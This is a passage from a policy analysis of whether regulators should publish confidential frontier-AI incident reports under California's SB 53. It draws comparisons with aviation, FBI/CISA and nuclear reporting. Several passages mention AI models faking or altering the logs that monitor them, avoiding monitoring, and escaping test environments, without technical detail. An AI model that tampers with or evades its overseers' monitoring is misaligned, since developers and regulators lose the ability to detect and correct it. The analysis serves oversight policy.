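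Companies may also withhold information when their competitors do. Arnold and Llerena observe that firms that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Confidential reporting lets a company disclose information to regulators without looking more dangerous than competitors that disclose nothing.

Trade secrets are a narrower problem. To explain how a model got around its restrictions, a developer may have to describe how it trains or supervises the model. Removing the company's name would not stop competitors from copying a training method.

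The risk from attackers is probably the best reason for withholding some details permanently. An account of how a model disabled its monitoring could show an intruder or a disloyal employee how to do the same. Developers also train new models on public text, so a detailed account might teach a later model how to evade similar controls. Officials cannot take back a published document, and while some weaknesses take a few days to fix, others come from methods that the whole industry uses and cannot quickly replace.

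Some of these arguments justify more secrecy than others. The danger from attackers depends on technical details, which an agency can remove. Companies that fear bad publicity mainly fear being named, and with only six companies, readers may be able to identify one even if the agency removes its name.

### The case for publication

Other developers may need a warning more than anyone else. The leading companies train and monitor their models in similar ways, so a failure at one could easily happen at another. But neither California's law nor New York's provides for sending reports to other developers. Unless the company that had the failure or an official warned them, their engineers might learn nothing until the annual report, and perhaps not even then.

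Outsiders also notice things that companies and agencies miss. In 2026 they detected the July attack, found the agents' faked logs and noticed that OpenAI seemed not to have published risk assessments it had promised, as Forlini reported. Cal OES would struggle to employ enough specialists to replace them.

Arnold and Llerena also note that in the days after OpenAI's disclosure, academics, skeptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors analyzed the public facts online and worked out what was missing. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher, asked how hard the test environment had been to escape and what incentives the models had been given. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to warn the public and vulnerable companies where appropriate.

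The public learns some of this information from companies' voluntary disclosures. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, OpenAI has published six reports about its own models. But Rishi Bommasani, part of a Stanford group that tracks AI companies' openness, told CalMatters that only three of the 13 companies in a recent study regularly reported incidents. The average transparency score the group gives companies had also fallen over the previous year. If regulators published comparable accounts from every developer, a company would no longer look worse merely because it had been more open.

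Publication would also serve the stated aims of SB 53. In its findings, the California Legislature wrote that it needed to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks", and that public trust would benefit from more information about what frontier models can do. According to Ziosi, the Carnegie study of SB 53 describes the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may adopt rules that don't work, and if they wait, people may get hurt. Confidential reports can help officials with this problem, but voters and independent researchers cannot judge the resulting policies without seeing some of the evidence.

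### What aviation and cybersecurity agencies publish

American aviation has a confidential reporting system that publishes a great deal. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport, killing all 92 people on board. After a United Airlines crew made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain, United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

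Since the Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have sent reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts can phone the person who filed a report to clarify it before they remove names and other identifying details. If the report describes a current hazard, they alert the aviation authorities. They also publish a monthly newsletter and a searchable database of many of the reports, largely in the reporters' own words.

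The number of reports has grown from a few hundred a month in the early years to roughly 8,000 a month, with more than two million in total. Publication plainly has not stopped people from reporting, but pilots also benefit from doing so. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not penalize a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days, with exceptions for crimes and accidents. SB 53 offers developers no similar protection.

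Published reports are also easier to keep anonymous in aviation than in frontier AI. Thousands of pilots could have written an account of a tired crew choosing the wrong runway, but an account of a frontier model tampering with its logs could come from perhaps six companies. Even with 100,000 reports a year, NASA warns readers not to treat the numbers as a measure of how often hazards occur, because people choose whether to report. An annual count from Cal OES would need a similar warning.

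Victims of online crime file private complaints with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which publishes annual totals. For 2024 it counted 859,532 complaints and about $16.6 billion in reported losses, broken down by type of crime, state and victims' age. The FBI can publish detailed tables without exposing most victims because it receives so many complaints, but Cal OES could not safely do the same with two incidents.

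Technical advisories would be easier to imitate. In April 2024, the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and European partners published one about Akira, a group that locks victims' files and demands a ransom. The agencies reported that Akira had hit more than 250 organizations and taken about $42 million, and explained how the group broke in and how to stop it. They did not need to name the victims. An advisory like this can share lessons about the cause of an incident even when there are too few incidents to publish statistics. For example, the advice to require a second proof of identity for remote access would have been just as useful if Akira had attacked only one organization.

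In 2022, Congress also required CISA to publish anonymized findings and recommendations every quarter, based on the cyber incidents that critical infrastructure companies must report, whereas California's reports will come out once a year. When CISA drafted the detailed rules in 2024, it expected them to cover about 316,000 organizations, which would submit about 210,000 reports through 2033.

Neither field matches frontier AI perfectly. A company that criminals have hacked is mainly a victim, while a developer whose model escapes may be responsible for the harm, so developers have more to fear from publicity. In this respect frontier AI is closer to nuclear power. The US has fewer than 100 operating reactors, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts short event notices that name the plant, often within days, but withholds sensitive security information. A nuclear operator that responded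 to bad publicity by reporting less would risk getting caught by the federal inspectors who work at the plants, whereas Cal OES has no inspectors inside AI companies.

### Ways to publish part of a report

#### Releasing it later

Delaying publication works well when the danger comes from a weakness the developer can fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. A regulator could likewise wait until a developer had closed a security hole, but set a deadline so that the developer could not postpone publication forever.

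Delaying publication would give less protection to trade secrets, which can stay valuable for years, and to a company's reputation. Officials would still have to remove some passages. California's Legislature would probably need to change SB 53 to make delayed release routine, because the public records exemption has no end date and the annual report has to be anonymous. The Legislature could, for instance, end the exemption for an incident report after two years, except for passages that would still help an attacker.

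#### Describing the failure without the company

Cal OES could use its annual report to explain causes rather than recount each event. In Fir's case, officials could write that a model had altered the logs its developer used to monitor it, and advise companies to keep a second copy that the model cannot change. They could leave out the month, the biological research and the model's abilities. Readers might still suspect Fir, but they would have less evidence, and Cedar's engineers would get the advice they needed.

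Cal OES might have to ask Fir what caused the incident, because the required report doesn't have to explain the cause. New York's office could use a regulation to require an explanation. It could also send a confidential bulletin to every company on its register without waiting for the annual report. The act does not expressly provide for such bulletins, but a general warning would reveal far less than forwarding Fir's report.

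The AI Office is better placed than either state to write useful summaries, because final incident reports under the Code of Practice include a root cause analysis. It could publish common causes once a year without revealing any developer's technical details. With only a few companies reporting, it would still be hard to hide which one was involved, so the Office might have to combine incidents from several years.

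#### Checking private reports against public claims

Regulators could also publish a short statement on whether a company's private filings match what it tells the public. Suppose Birch writes in a transparency report that its monitoring reliably catches models that break the rules, but its confidential summary to Cal OES describes a model that repeatedly avoided the same monitoring. Officials could state that the two documents were inconsistent without revealing how the model avoided detection. Financial auditors similarly publish an opinion on a company's accounts but keep their working papers private.

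This would make good use of the regulators' access, because nobody else can compare the documents. It would also avoid the small-numbers problem, since the statement would name the company and keep only the evidence secret. But a favorable statement could mislead people, because the documents would also match if Birch had left the failure out of both. Officials would have to examine the underlying tests and logs before they could vouch for the claim itself, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand them. The need-to-know rule might also prevent Cal OES from publishing even a brief conclusion about an internal-use summary.

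New York's office has more freedom because it could compare companies by name in its annual report. The EU's AI Office is in the strongest position because it can check public claims against a full Model Report and demand more evidence.

California has begun to create outside checkers who might do this work. Governor Newsom recently announced that he had signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations to assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. A California Assembly analysis describes the organizations under SB 813 as "super-auditors" that could assess whether a model exceeds the legal minimum. Technology trade associations opposed SB 813. The administration's November recommendations would go further by making independent testing and verification compulsory during training, development and deployment. If the Legislature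 adopts them, it could require the checkers to publish their conclusions while keeping the evidence confidential.

AB 1, the bill introduced in December, would give Cal OES more power to inform the public itself. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the office could issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or disclose information about one. Developers would have to report incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The bill would also expand the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the summer's losses of control, giving Cal OES more cases to describe.

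The bill would have the state assign evaluators to work inside large developers, defined as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whatever their revenue. With evaluators on site, a company that feared publicity would find it harder to hide an incident. That would weaken the main argument for secrecy, although officials would still need to withhold details that could help an attacker.
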